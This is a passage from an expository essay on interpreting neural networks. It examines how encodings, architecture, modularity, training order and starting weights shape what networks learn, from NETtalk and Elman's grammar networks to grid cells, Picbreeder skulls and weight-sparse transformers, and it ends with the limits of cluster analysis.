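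The designers built the parts of a syllable into the encoding, so someone who didn't know the encoding might mistakenly report that the network had discovered them. Plaut and McClelland say that the independence of these parts arises directly from how explicit their representations make the structure of the task. But the network must have learned during training that the vowel in an exception such as "have" depends on the consonants, because nothing in the encoding marks the word as an exception or connects its vowel to its consonants.

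Bullinaria (1994), in *Representation, Learning, Generalization and Damage in Neural Network Models of Reading Aloud*, objected that an encoding like this may leave too much of the work to the person who chooses it. Bullinaria used the same moving window of letters as NETtalk, which had required someone to line up letters with sounds by hand. The word "ace" has three letters but two sounds, so one letter must be silent, and it could be any of the three. Bullinaria calculated the network's error for all three alignments and trained it on the one with the least error. Over many words, the network came to favor the sensible alignment. The best versions learned every training word and got over 95% on a standard set of made-up words. So at least some of the structure that designers supply can be left to training, with no obvious loss of accuracy.

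### Problems whose inputs hide the rule

In *Trading Spaces*, published in 1997, Andy Clark and Chris Thornton offered a general account of why encoding matters so much. In a *type-1* problem, the values of the inputs predict the output directly, so a learner can find the solution by counting which values go with which outputs. In a *type-2* problem, the output depends on a relation between the inputs, and the counts reveal little until somebody or something recodes the inputs. Their example has two whole-number inputs, shown here with a column for the recoding:

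| First input | Second input | Output | Difference between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each value of the first input goes with an output of 1 exactly half the time. The second input is only slightly more useful, since a 2 goes with an output of 1 in two cases out of three. The last column makes it obvious that the output is 1 when the inputs differ by 1.

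The two-switch task is also type-2. Knowing that one switch is on says nothing about the answer, but the number of switches that are on settles it, and in the trained network hidden unit A computed that number. Networks can therefore find a recoding for themselves. Clark and Thornton's worry was that there are endlessly many possible recodings, so a learner without guidance has little hope of finding the right one in a hard case. A helpful encoding does the recoding in advance. (Training order is another remedy they considered.)

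Commentators disputed both the distinction and the evidence. Nick Chater replied that the distinction was not well defined and that the two classes seemed to cover the same problems. Clark and Thornton had treated parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, as a pure type-2 problem, and had cited the failure of networks to generalize on it. Robert Damper answered that generalization is not a relevant test for parity, so the failure is not evidence about the learning method. The no-free-lunch results lend this some support. Neither reply addresses the narrower point, illustrated by the table, that the same facts can be easy or hard to learn from depending on which columns a learner receives.

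### Grid cells and the choice of output

Output encodings can matter just as much. Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several research groups trained networks to track position from information about movement, and found hidden units with similar patterns. This looked like a success for explanatory inversion, because the researchers had specified only the task and a structure known from the brain had apparently emerged.

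In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different design choices. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They did not appear when the output was a pair of coordinates, or when each output unit had to be active around its own spot, with activity fading smoothly with distance. They did appear when the target for each output unit was a peak surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, but only for suitable widths. The width also influenced the spacing of the grid.

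Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published one of the original models, replied that these results were expected. Their earlier theory had predicted which output targets would produce triangular grids, and they argued that the new simulations agreed with it. In outline, a target with a suppressed ring favours hidden units whose activity repeats at a particular spacing, and if activations cannot be negative, a triangular pattern suits such a target best. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory fitted the trained networks only loosely.

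The two sides disagree about whether the grids are fragile or predictable, but on either view the grids depend on the output encoding. The specification "track your position" is not enough to produce them, so an explanation of the hidden units that covers the task but not the shape of the targets omits one of their causes.

### Numbers and digit order in transformers

Arithmetic is a cleaner case, because everyone agrees on the right answers and only the way of writing them changes. A transformer that generates text writes its answer from left to right. The first digit of 4,998 + 1 is 4, but the first digit of 4,999 + 1 is 5, so the network has to work out every carry before it writes anything. With the digits reversed, a much simpler procedure works, because each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. This explains the advantage that Teney and colleagues noted.

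Another choice is how to divide a number up. Language models usually receive a long number as several pieces, called tokens, and have to combine them to recover its size. In 2025, Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu and colleagues proposed FoNE, which represents each number as a single token made of waves. The waves work like clock hands, one completing a turn every 10, another every 100, and so on. For 47, the first hand is at 7 tenths of a turn and the second at 47 hundredths. For 38, they are at 8 tenths and 38 hundredths. Adding the turns puts the first hand at 15 tenths, which is the same position as 5 tenths, and the second at 85 hundredths. The first hand gives the last digit of the sum, 5, and the second gives the whole sum, 85.

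On addition of six-digit decimal numbers, FoNE needed 64 times less training data to reach 99% accuracy than encodings that split numbers into digits or the usual tokens. Its designers took the idea from earlier studies that had found wave-like features inside language models trained on ordinary text. Training had produced those features, but an analyst who found the same ones in a model that uses FoNE would have to check how much of them was already in the input.

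## How architecture, modularity and training order build in assumptions

The encoding determines what reaches a network, but its builders also choose how to connect the units, where the weights start and in what order the examples arrive. Clark, in *Minimal Rationalism* (1993), lists three ways to help a network that cannot learn its task unaided:

- set some of the weights by hand before training;
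- choose an architecture that suits the task, for example by dividing the network into parts;
- arrange the training data, for example by presenting easy cases first.

Clark argues that there is no reliable distinction between giving a network knowledge by setting its weights, where it stores what it learns, and building a container for that knowledge by choosing its architecture. Hand-set weights can send some inputs to one group of hidden units and other inputs to another, which divides the network into parts as a choice of architecture might. In the extreme case, a weight fixed at 0 has the same effect as a missing connection. Arranging the data can break a problem into the same pieces. In this sense, Clark thinks setting weights, choosing an architecture and arranging data are functionally equivalent.

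An ordinary computer keeps its processor separate from the data it works on. In a neural network, the same weights store the information and carry out the processing, so Clark sees no clean line between built-in structure and built-in knowledge. The two differ only in degree. An architecture with three parts might build in the very general fact that the problem has three parts, while hand-set weights can build in something as specific as the solution to the two-switch task.

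### Clark's minimal rationalism

Clark's *minimal rationalism* falls between rationalism, which holds that much knowledge is inborn, and empiricism, which holds that it comes from experience. On Clark's view, a learner starts with only the small biases that, in normal surroundings, will lead it to the knowledge it needs.

Newborn babies, for example, prefer to look at faces. They might have a detailed description of a face in their brains from birth, but a detector for three high-contrast blobs, placed like two eyes and a mouth, would be enough. Suppose that faces make up 10% of what a baby sees and that the detector passes on only what triggers it. The circuits behind the detector might then receive 99% faces, and would quickly come to specialize in them. (The percentages are Clark's illustration, not measurements.)

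Clark's other example is the two-switch task. The error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights. Gradient descent always moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a shallow valley when there is a deeper one elsewhere. The landscape for the two-switch task has such valleys, but small random starting weights put the network in a region from which it can reach a solution without getting stuck. Starting with small random weights is therefore a useful bias, even though they contain no part of the solution.

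In a simulation that Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi published in 1991, organisms received information about the location of nearby food and had to learn to move towards it. Each organism had two networks, which both received this information. A "standard" network controlled movement and learned during the organism's life. A "teaching" network supplied the targets it learned from, so nobody had to specify the correct movements, as ordinary training would have required. The teaching network's weights and the standard network's starting weights changed only through simulated evolution, in which the organisms that ate most had offspring with slightly altered weights.

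After about twenty generations of a hundred organisms each, the organisms were good at finding food. One might suspect that the teaching network had evolved the solution and the standard network merely copied it. Nolfi and Parisi ran several tests:

- When the teaching network controlled movement directly, the organism ate about 150 fewer items in its lifetime than when the standard network learned from it. The best lesson was evidently not always the best move.
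- When the standard network had to act without learning, it did terribly, so its starting weights did not contain the solution either.
- When they replaced those starting weights with random ones and kept the evolved teacher, the organism could no longer learn to approach food at all.

The pupil network could not find food with its starting weights, but it needed them to learn how. The teacher network had evolved alongside those weights, and its teaching seems to have suited a pupil that started with them. In another version, the two networks taught each other. Neither could find food at birth, but together they learned to do so almost as well as the original pair.

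Clark says that such weights contain real information, a kind of "knowledge" about how to learn from a particular position in the landscape, which no sentence about food or movement can express. It is doubtful that this counts as knowledge. Stich relays a suggestion by the philosopher William Ramsey that connectionists' talk of representation explains nothing, and this whole experiment can be described without it. Either way, an analyst could examine the starting weights and find nothing related to the task, even though those weights are one of the main causes of what the network later learned.

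### Dividing a network into parts

*Modularity* is the division of a network into parts that handle separate parts of a task. In 1990, Dennis Norris gave an example of designed modularity with networks that learned to name the weekday of a given date, as some people with savant abilities can. This is a type-2 problem, because knowing only the day, month or year is almost no help in working out the weekday.

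The weekday of a date can be calculated in three steps. January 5, 2026 was a Monday. December begins 334 days after January does, or 47 weeks and 5 days, so December 5 falls five days later in the week, on a Saturday. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and a day, so December 5, 2027 is a Sunday. Norris used three subnetworks, one each for the days of a base month, the shift between months and the shift between years, and together they solved the problem. According to Clark, a single undivided network could not solve it from the same data.

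This kind of help requires someone to already know how the task divides into parts, which is much of what explanatory inversion was supposed to reveal.

The best-known test of modularity concerns vision. In primates, largely separate brain pathways process what an object is and where it is. In 1989, Jay Rueckl, Kyle Cave and Stephen Kosslyn asked whether this division has a computational advantage. The input to their networks was a 5 × 5 grid containing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, which makes 81 pictures. Each network had 18 hidden units. Nine output units indicated the shape and nine indicated the position.

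Some networks connected every hidden unit to all the outputs, while others connected some hidden units only to the "what" outputs and the rest only to the "where" outputs. The divided networks could do better, but only if both parts had enough units. The best split gave 14 hidden units to "what" and 4 to "where", because naming the shape was much harder. An undivided network has to adjust the same hidden units for both jobs, and a change that helps with one may hurt the other.

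In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto tried to get the division without imposing it. They gave the same pictures to several subnetworks of different designs, and a signal indicating whether to report "what" or "where". Another network, the gate, learned how much each subnetwork should contribute to the answer. Subnetworks that did well on an example received more of the training on similar ones, so they gradually specialized. A subnetwork with no hidden units learned "where", which doesn't require them, and one with hidden units learned "what".

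This modularity is at least partly *emergent*, because nobody assigned a job to any particular subnetwork. But the designers supplied the separate subnetworks, the competition between them and the signal that distinguished the jobs. They also acknowledged that a function can be split up in many ways, and that getting a desirable split requires suitable restrictions, which may have to come from knowledge of the task.

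The advantage of modularity depends on how error is measured, though the two seem to have little to do with each other. John Bullinaria later simulated the evolution of networks for the what-and-where task, in which the number of shared hidden units could evolve. Modular networks did better with squared error, but networks that shared their hidden units did better with *cross-entropy*, another standard measure.

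Squared error and cross-entropy differ most when an output unit is confidently wrong. Suppose a unit with an S-shaped activation curve from 0 to 1 outputs 0.01 when the target is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to the unit's summed input is 2 × (0.01 − 1) × 0.01 × 0.99, or about −0.02. With cross-entropy it is −0.99, about fifty times steeper. A network trained on squared error can therefore take a long time to correct outputs that become confidently wrong early in training, and keeping the two jobs apart may help it avoid such errors.

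In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2007), Bullinaria concluded that shared architectures are often the most efficient, but that modularity can emerge reliably under physical limits, such as how many connections a brain has room for. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson similarly found in 2013 that simulated evolution produced much more modular networks when it penalized each connection. So an analyst who finds separate modules in a network can't conclude from that alone that the task has separate parts, because the error measure or a penalty on connections may have produced the modules instead.

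### Starting small

Jeffrey Elman's work on grammar, published in 1991 and 1993, is the standard example of helping a network by arranging its data. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language that resembled English. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "boys who chase the dog run", where the last verb has to agree with "boys" although "dog" is closer. The network read one word at a time, and its memory was a set of extra units that held a copy of its previous hidden activations.

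When Elman trained the network on simple and complex sentences together, it failed. It succeeded when training began with 10,000 simple sentences and then used mixtures with a growing share of complex ones.

Elman also got this result without sorting the sentences. He trained the network on the full mixture from the beginning, but wiped its memory after every three or four words, and then at longer and longer intervals until he stopped wiping it altogether. At first, the network could learn only from short sentences and short stretches of long ones. This is Clark's best evidence for functional equivalence, because changing the network had the same effect as changing the data.

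Elman and Clark saw a parallel with children, who hear simpler sentences at first and whose memory improves with age. Stich was skeptical, partly because backpropagation is an implausible account of how brains learn. A trained network might resemble an adult speaker in some useful way even if its training was nothing like childhood.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut raised a more basic problem in 1999. They ran similar simulations, and their networks learned from the full mixture without needing to start small. When they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences made learning worse. They suggested that Elman's network might have failed because its random starting weights were too small. Small starting weights were the remedy in the two-switch task, so whether they help or hurt can depend closely on the problem.

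Rohde and Plaut's result is consistent with Clark's point that different kinds of help can have the same effect, and it adds another example if larger starting weights can replace carefully ordered training sentences. But it weakens any inference from "the network learned only with this help" to "the task requires this help". Elman explained the failure in terms of the structure of grammar, when the actual cause may have been a setting unrelated to grammar.

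### Putting a chosen bias into the starting weights

Nolfi and Parisi let evolution find useful starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to produce starting weights with a bias they chose beforehand. A Bayesian *prior* is the probability assigned to each hypothesis before any data arrive. Their prior covered artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as one or more copies of AB (AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on). It gave higher probability to languages with shorter definitions.

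To transfer the prior to a network, they used *meta-learning*, or learning to learn:

1. Draw a language at random according to the prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy would have done better on the test.

McCoy and Griffiths repeated this for 25,000 languages. They distinguish the method from ordinary pre-training, in which a network learns from a lot of data before training on its final task. They also tried ordinary pre-training, but it didn't work well for this purpose.

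They then tested the network on 56 unseen languages. With the new starting weights, it needed roughly as many examples to reach a given score as a Bayesian learner built by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, while a standard network of the same design needed about ten times as many. It was also much faster than the Bayesian learner, taking at most two and a half minutes per language rather than between a minute and seven days.

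The benefit for real English was smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model is choosing between. The new starting weights reduced it from 19.75 to 19.67. The reduction was larger, from 57.4 to 51.2, for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the data, as expected of an inductive bias, which matters most when the data leave many possibilities open. The new starting weights also improved the network's handling of deeply nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which is consistent with the kind of repetition in the artificial languages. The method worked less well for transformers.

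*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network received only a good starting point for learning, not the bias that McCoy and Griffiths had chosen. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, but once this network starts training on a new language, the error measure does not include the prior. McCoy and Griffiths had also stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its training strings better and new strings worse.

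They also questioned the scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. A network that has learned the rule should be able to tell when a string is complete, whatever its length. Well and colleagues tested runs of up to 1,000:

| Training strings | Longest run of a's in training | Score on common strings (out of 1) | Longest run completed correctly |
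|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for strings of any length. The network handled strings much longer than those it was trained on, so it had not simply memorized strings, but its counting drifted and more data did not fix this. As a higher-level account, "it matches the a's with the b's" therefore describes the Bayesian learner exactly, but the network only up to about 40.

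In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that meta-learning had given the starting weights reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simple languages. Training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000 different ones. If they are right, McCoy and Griffiths made a network that learns quickly but were mistaken about why it does, even though they had designed the bias themselves. This would fit Clark's warning that the content of useful starting weights might be hard to state.

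### The same picture from two different networks

Two ways of helping a network learn its task might work equally well but leave it with different internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks in a setting where this difference is easy to see.

The examples came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a program made the next 15 by altering and combining the networks that drew them. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the center, and outputs the point's color. Coloring every point by a hidden unit's activation shows what that unit does across the whole picture.

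One of the bred networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to copy the skull. The trained network's hidden units look different from the bred network's, even though the two pictures look identical.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units correspond to the overall shape, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. The hidden units show irregular patches, and changing a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because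 the network produces the two sides of the skull separately when one mechanism could produce both, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

The trained network might be just as orderly in combinations of units as the bred one is in single units, so Kumar and colleagues recombined the activations in a standard way. This made them look slightly better organized. They also changed several weights at once in random directions, so that the result did not depend on which units they had picked. The bred skull still changed sensibly, and the trained one still lost its structure. They got similar results for a butterfly and an apple, and for networks using the same rule for hidden units as the two-switch example.

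They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The bred skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture directly. A single unit can make symmetry easy to inherit. If it applies a bell-shaped curve to the horizontal coordinate, it gives the same activation at 0.5 as at −0.5, and anything calculated from that unit alone will be symmetrical too. The network trained by gradient descent also had units of this type but did not use them this way.

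Breeding may favor orderly networks for another reason. It works by changing weights and letting people choose among the resulting pictures, so a network whose pictures remain attractive after a change is likely to have more descendants. The bred networks had in effect been selected for the property that Kumar and colleagues tested. This makes the difference less surprising, though no less real, and three pictures are a small sample.

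Breeding also has the severe drawback that it can't produce a chosen image on demand. People found the skull by following whatever looked interesting. When researchers in 2011 used the same evolutionary program to aim at particular Picbreeder images, it produced larger and more bloated networks than the originals. Supplying the right architecture isn't enough either. When Kumar and colleagues applied gradient descent to the skull network's original connections, before rearranging them into layers, all three attempts got stuck and failed to produce the picture.

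Later work suggests that gradient descent isn't the only cause of disorderly solutions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly solutions to such tasks, but only for a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new run of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images chose the images. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network had fairly smooth effects, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. The network therefore falls somewhere between the two that Kumar and colleagues compared, although it drew a different skull, so the comparison is loose.

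Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such errors and their disappearance are both weak evidence about what happens inside a model, because the trained skull network was fractured but had no visible errors.

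The two skull networks are a more serious problem for explanatory inversion than the differences between random seeds. Models that moved different verbs to form a question gave different outputs for some sentences, but the skull networks produce the same output at every point of the picture. Even so, "draw half a face, mirror it, and add a mouth" roughly describes how one of them works and is false of the other, the trained network. There may be no account of the trained network much shorter than a list of its weights.

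### Forcing most weights to zero

If the way a network reaches a solution affects how readable that solution is, one could train networks to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

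A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units or do many unrelated jobs. To test whether this makes models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues trained models with few connections on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

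The circuit for closing a string has 12 components and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later *attention head* (a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines which mark the model writes. This description covers the whole circuit and is the kind of higher-level account that Clark hoped for.

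Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, rather than counting the opening brackets, and checks whether the average is high enough. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 2/40, the same as one opening bracket in 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. They also got it to close a flat list twice by putting extra opening brackets in a comment. Long nested lists caused the same error in similarly capable dense models, which is some evidence that the sparse model's method was not peculiar to it.

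The sparse models required 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits easier to read but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In more complicated tasks, many components still had several functions at once.

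*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models. The gain in interpretability therefore does not come only from searching for small circuits.

Sparsity, like Norris's three subnetworks, is an assumption about what solutions look like, but it is much more general. It requires no knowledge of quotation marks or brackets, so the analyst can still discover something about how to handle them. However, the analyst only sees how a network does the task when connections are scarce, and a dense network might do it differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the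 type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar attempt on a second task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary and allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case any sparsity that made the models readable would also make them perform worse.

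## Reading a trained network by grouping its activations

Few people train networks to be readable, so an analyst usually has to work with whatever weights training produced. Cluster analysis, one of the oldest methods, uses only the hidden activations, not the weights.

### NETtalk and its hidden units

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained NETtalk to turn written English into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. The network received seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one, with the other six as context. For the "a" in "gave", the context includes the final "e". After each answer, the text moved along by one letter.

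Each of the window's seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The network had 18,629 trainable parameters. A version with 120 hidden units got 98% of the sounds right in the 1,000 most common English words, and 77% in a dictionary of 20,012 words before any training on that dictionary. Five passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%. With no hidden units, accuracy on the common words reached only 82%.

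Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the 80-unit network could hold about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly 2,000,000. The network could not have stored the words one by one, so it had to be using some other method. Looking at single hidden units revealed only a little of this method. About a fifth of the units were strongly active for any given letter. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once.

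### Building the tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore applied cluster analysis to a network that got 95% of the sounds right in the common words:

1. They recorded the 80 hidden activations for each letter of each word.
2. They averaged the activations for each letter-to-sound pair, such as "c" pronounced as k. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers.
3. They merged the two closest lists into a group.
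4. They kept merging the closest items or groups until only one group was left.

Suppose a network has only two hidden units. Their activations are 0.95 and 0.1 for the "a" of "gave", and 0.85 and 0.3 for the "a" of "brave". Both are a long "a", so they average to 0.9 and 0.2. Three more pairs might give:

| Letter and sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "a" in "gave" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "a" in "have" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
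| "c" in "cat" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "k" in "kit" | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The closest two are "c" and "k", at a distance of 0.1, so they merge first. The two kinds of "a" are √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 apart and merge next. Sejnowski and Rosenberg measured the distance between groups by their two most distant members. Here those are the "a" of "gave" and the "c" of "cat", which are √(0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.81 apart. In the resulting tree, the two pairs join only at the top. The analyst then examines the pairs and labels them "vowel" and "consonant".

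The real tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The vowels then divided mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Two more networks, trained from other random starting weights, produced the same broad groups, with some differences in detail. Clark relied on this result in grouping networks whose weights differ.

### How much the encoding and the spelling supplied

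The deepest division in the tree, between vowels and consonants, could have come from NETtalk's designers, because their output code already distinguished the two. Most of the output units stood for ways of making a sound in the mouth. The code gave vowels a height (high, medium or low) and consonants properties such as "stop" or "nasal".

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this possibility by giving each phoneme its own output unit, so no two phonemes shared any part of the code. The new network got 90% of the sounds right in 1,000 words it had not seen. Vowels and consonants still separated almost perfectly, so the division did not depend on the output code.

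The finer groups did change. Vowels now grouped by tongue position (front or back, high or low) and consonants by the letter that usually spells them, which is nearly the reverse of the first tree. Rosenberg had also averaged over sounds instead of letter-to-sound pairs and measured similarity differently, so it is hard to tell whether the networks differed or only the analyses. An analyst who had seen only one tree would have given a confident account of how NETtalk treats vowels, but that account would have depended on which tree it was.

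Rosenberg then checked whether the vowel groups showed up in the network's behavior. Vowels with similar tongue positions should be easy to confuse, and the network did tend to confuse them. But Rosenberg also tried the same analysis on the dictionary, with no network involved, using only how often each vowel is spelled with each letter. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for instance, are both made at the back of the mouth, and both are spelled with "o" or "u" about equally often. The figures below are correlations between the textbook positions of ten vowels and the positions reconstructed from each kind of data:

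| Data | Front or back | High or low |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The network's errors | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spelling alone | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each reconstruction had three or four adjustable weights for only ten vowels. Random data would typically give correlations of about 0.6 or 0.7. Even so, spelling alone recovered the front-to-back order of the vowels as well as the hidden units did. It recovered height less well, and Rosenberg suggested that height might depend on several letters together. If so, the hidden activations contained information that counts of single letters miss.

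### Word classes and logical bands

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) reported a similar result for words. A network read sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. According to *Tracing Back to the Origins* (2023), the training text contained 10,000 sentences of two or three words, and the network had 31 input units and 150 hidden units. Each word had its own input unit, so the encoding made "dog" no more similar to "cat" than to "eat".

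Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word and clustered the averages. Nouns separated from verbs, then divided into animate and inanimate things. The verbs divided partly by whether they take an object. Nobody had labeled any word as a noun, which made this a better case for explanatory inversion than NETtalk. However, a program had generated the sentences by filling templates, such as a person, a verb of eating and a food, with words from lists, so the classes were already in the text before training.

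Single hidden units are sometimes readable without any averaging. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) examined the network mentioned earlier that judged simple arguments. They used *value units*, which are most active when their summed input is close to one particular value. For each hidden unit, they plotted a dot for every problem in the training set, with the unit's activation as the horizontal position and a random height to keep the dots from overlapping. The dots fell into distinct bands, and the problems in nearly every band shared an interpretable property.

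One such property was the main connective, the word that joins the two parts of a statement. "If A then B; A; therefore B" is valid, and so is "A or B; not A; therefore B". Berkeley points out that a network has to distinguish "if" from "or" to judge such arguments, so an analyst could predict this property before examining the network. Finding it is a good sign that the bands are not arbitrary. It reveals less about this network's particular method, since any network that succeeds at the task must register the connective somehow.

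Whether bands appear also depends partly on the type of unit. Networks with the usual S-shaped units may not produce them. If they don't, choosing value units is a way of building in readability, as forcing weights to zero is. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* accepts that bands make value unit networks easier to interpret, but says Berkeley was premature in concluding from them that a network's states differ less from symbols than expected.

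### Thornton's objection

Clark called a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, quotes this hope and argues that it is misplaced. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had counted which words appeared in the two places before and the two places after each common word in a large collection of messages from online discussion groups. They then clustered words with similar counts. Without using a network, they got groups that closely resembled Elman's and were in some cases better.

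For example, in the four sentences "dogs chase cats", "cats chase dogs", "dogs see cats" and "cats see dogs", the words "dogs" and "cats" each come once before "chase", once before "see", once after "chase" and once after "see". Their counts match exactly, so they form a group. "Chase" and "see" form another group for the same reason, so simple counting separates the nouns from the verbs.

Thornton concluded that analyses like Elman's mainly describe the text a network was trained on, not the network. That goes a little too far, because a tree made from a network's activations is still a fact about the network, which could have learned to predict words without giving nouns similar activations. Thornton also conceded that Finch and Chater's result amounts to a theory of what the network computes, much like Marr's top level. The result doesn't explain how the network computes it.

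This is still a serious problem for explanatory inversion. If an analyst can get the same groups by counting neighbors, training a network first is a roundabout way to study language, worthwhile only if the network's groups go beyond the obvious counts, as some do. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an Elman-type network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Its clusters reflected the whole path through the grammar so far, to the extent that the path mattered for predicting the next symbol. A table of immediate neighbors would not contain that information.

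It is too easy to reply that the path is also a statistical property of the strings, because there are so many statistics that one can probably be found to match any tree. Thornton lists many other examples, including counts over longer stretches, counts that skip words, and counts repeated after replacing words with their classes. Identifying which of these a network has learned would tell us something about the network.

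### Information that is present but not used

Even when the groups go beyond the statistics of the data, cluster analysis can find a distinction in the activations that the network doesn't use. In the four-item example, only unit 1 separates vowels from consonants. If every weight leaving unit 1 were 0, the unit could not affect the output, but the tree would be the same because it doesn't depend on those weights.

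Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, found a less extreme case in a reading network with 300 hidden units. The clusters looked sensible, with vowels and silent letters each grouped together. But the "i" of "give" was grouped with that of "gibe", and the "i" of "pint" with that of "tint", although the network pronounced all four words correctly, so the cluster tree would have led a reader to predict mistakes that the network did not make. Bullinaria's explanation is that the network does not use the distances that cluster analysis measures. Its output weights respond to particular directions in the hidden activations, and two words can be close together overall but on opposite sides along the direction that determines the pronunciation.

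Bullinaria therefore preferred to examine the activations along the directions given by the output weights, one for each sound. This answers the objection well for a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the next layer's weights lead to more hidden units rather than to recognizable sounds, so they are much harder to interpret.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, still defends clusters as a network's representations, but adds two conditions. What a cluster represents depends on the network's outputs as well as its inputs, and a useful description of clusters has to correspond to causal processes inside the network. A tree alone cannot show that the second condition holds.

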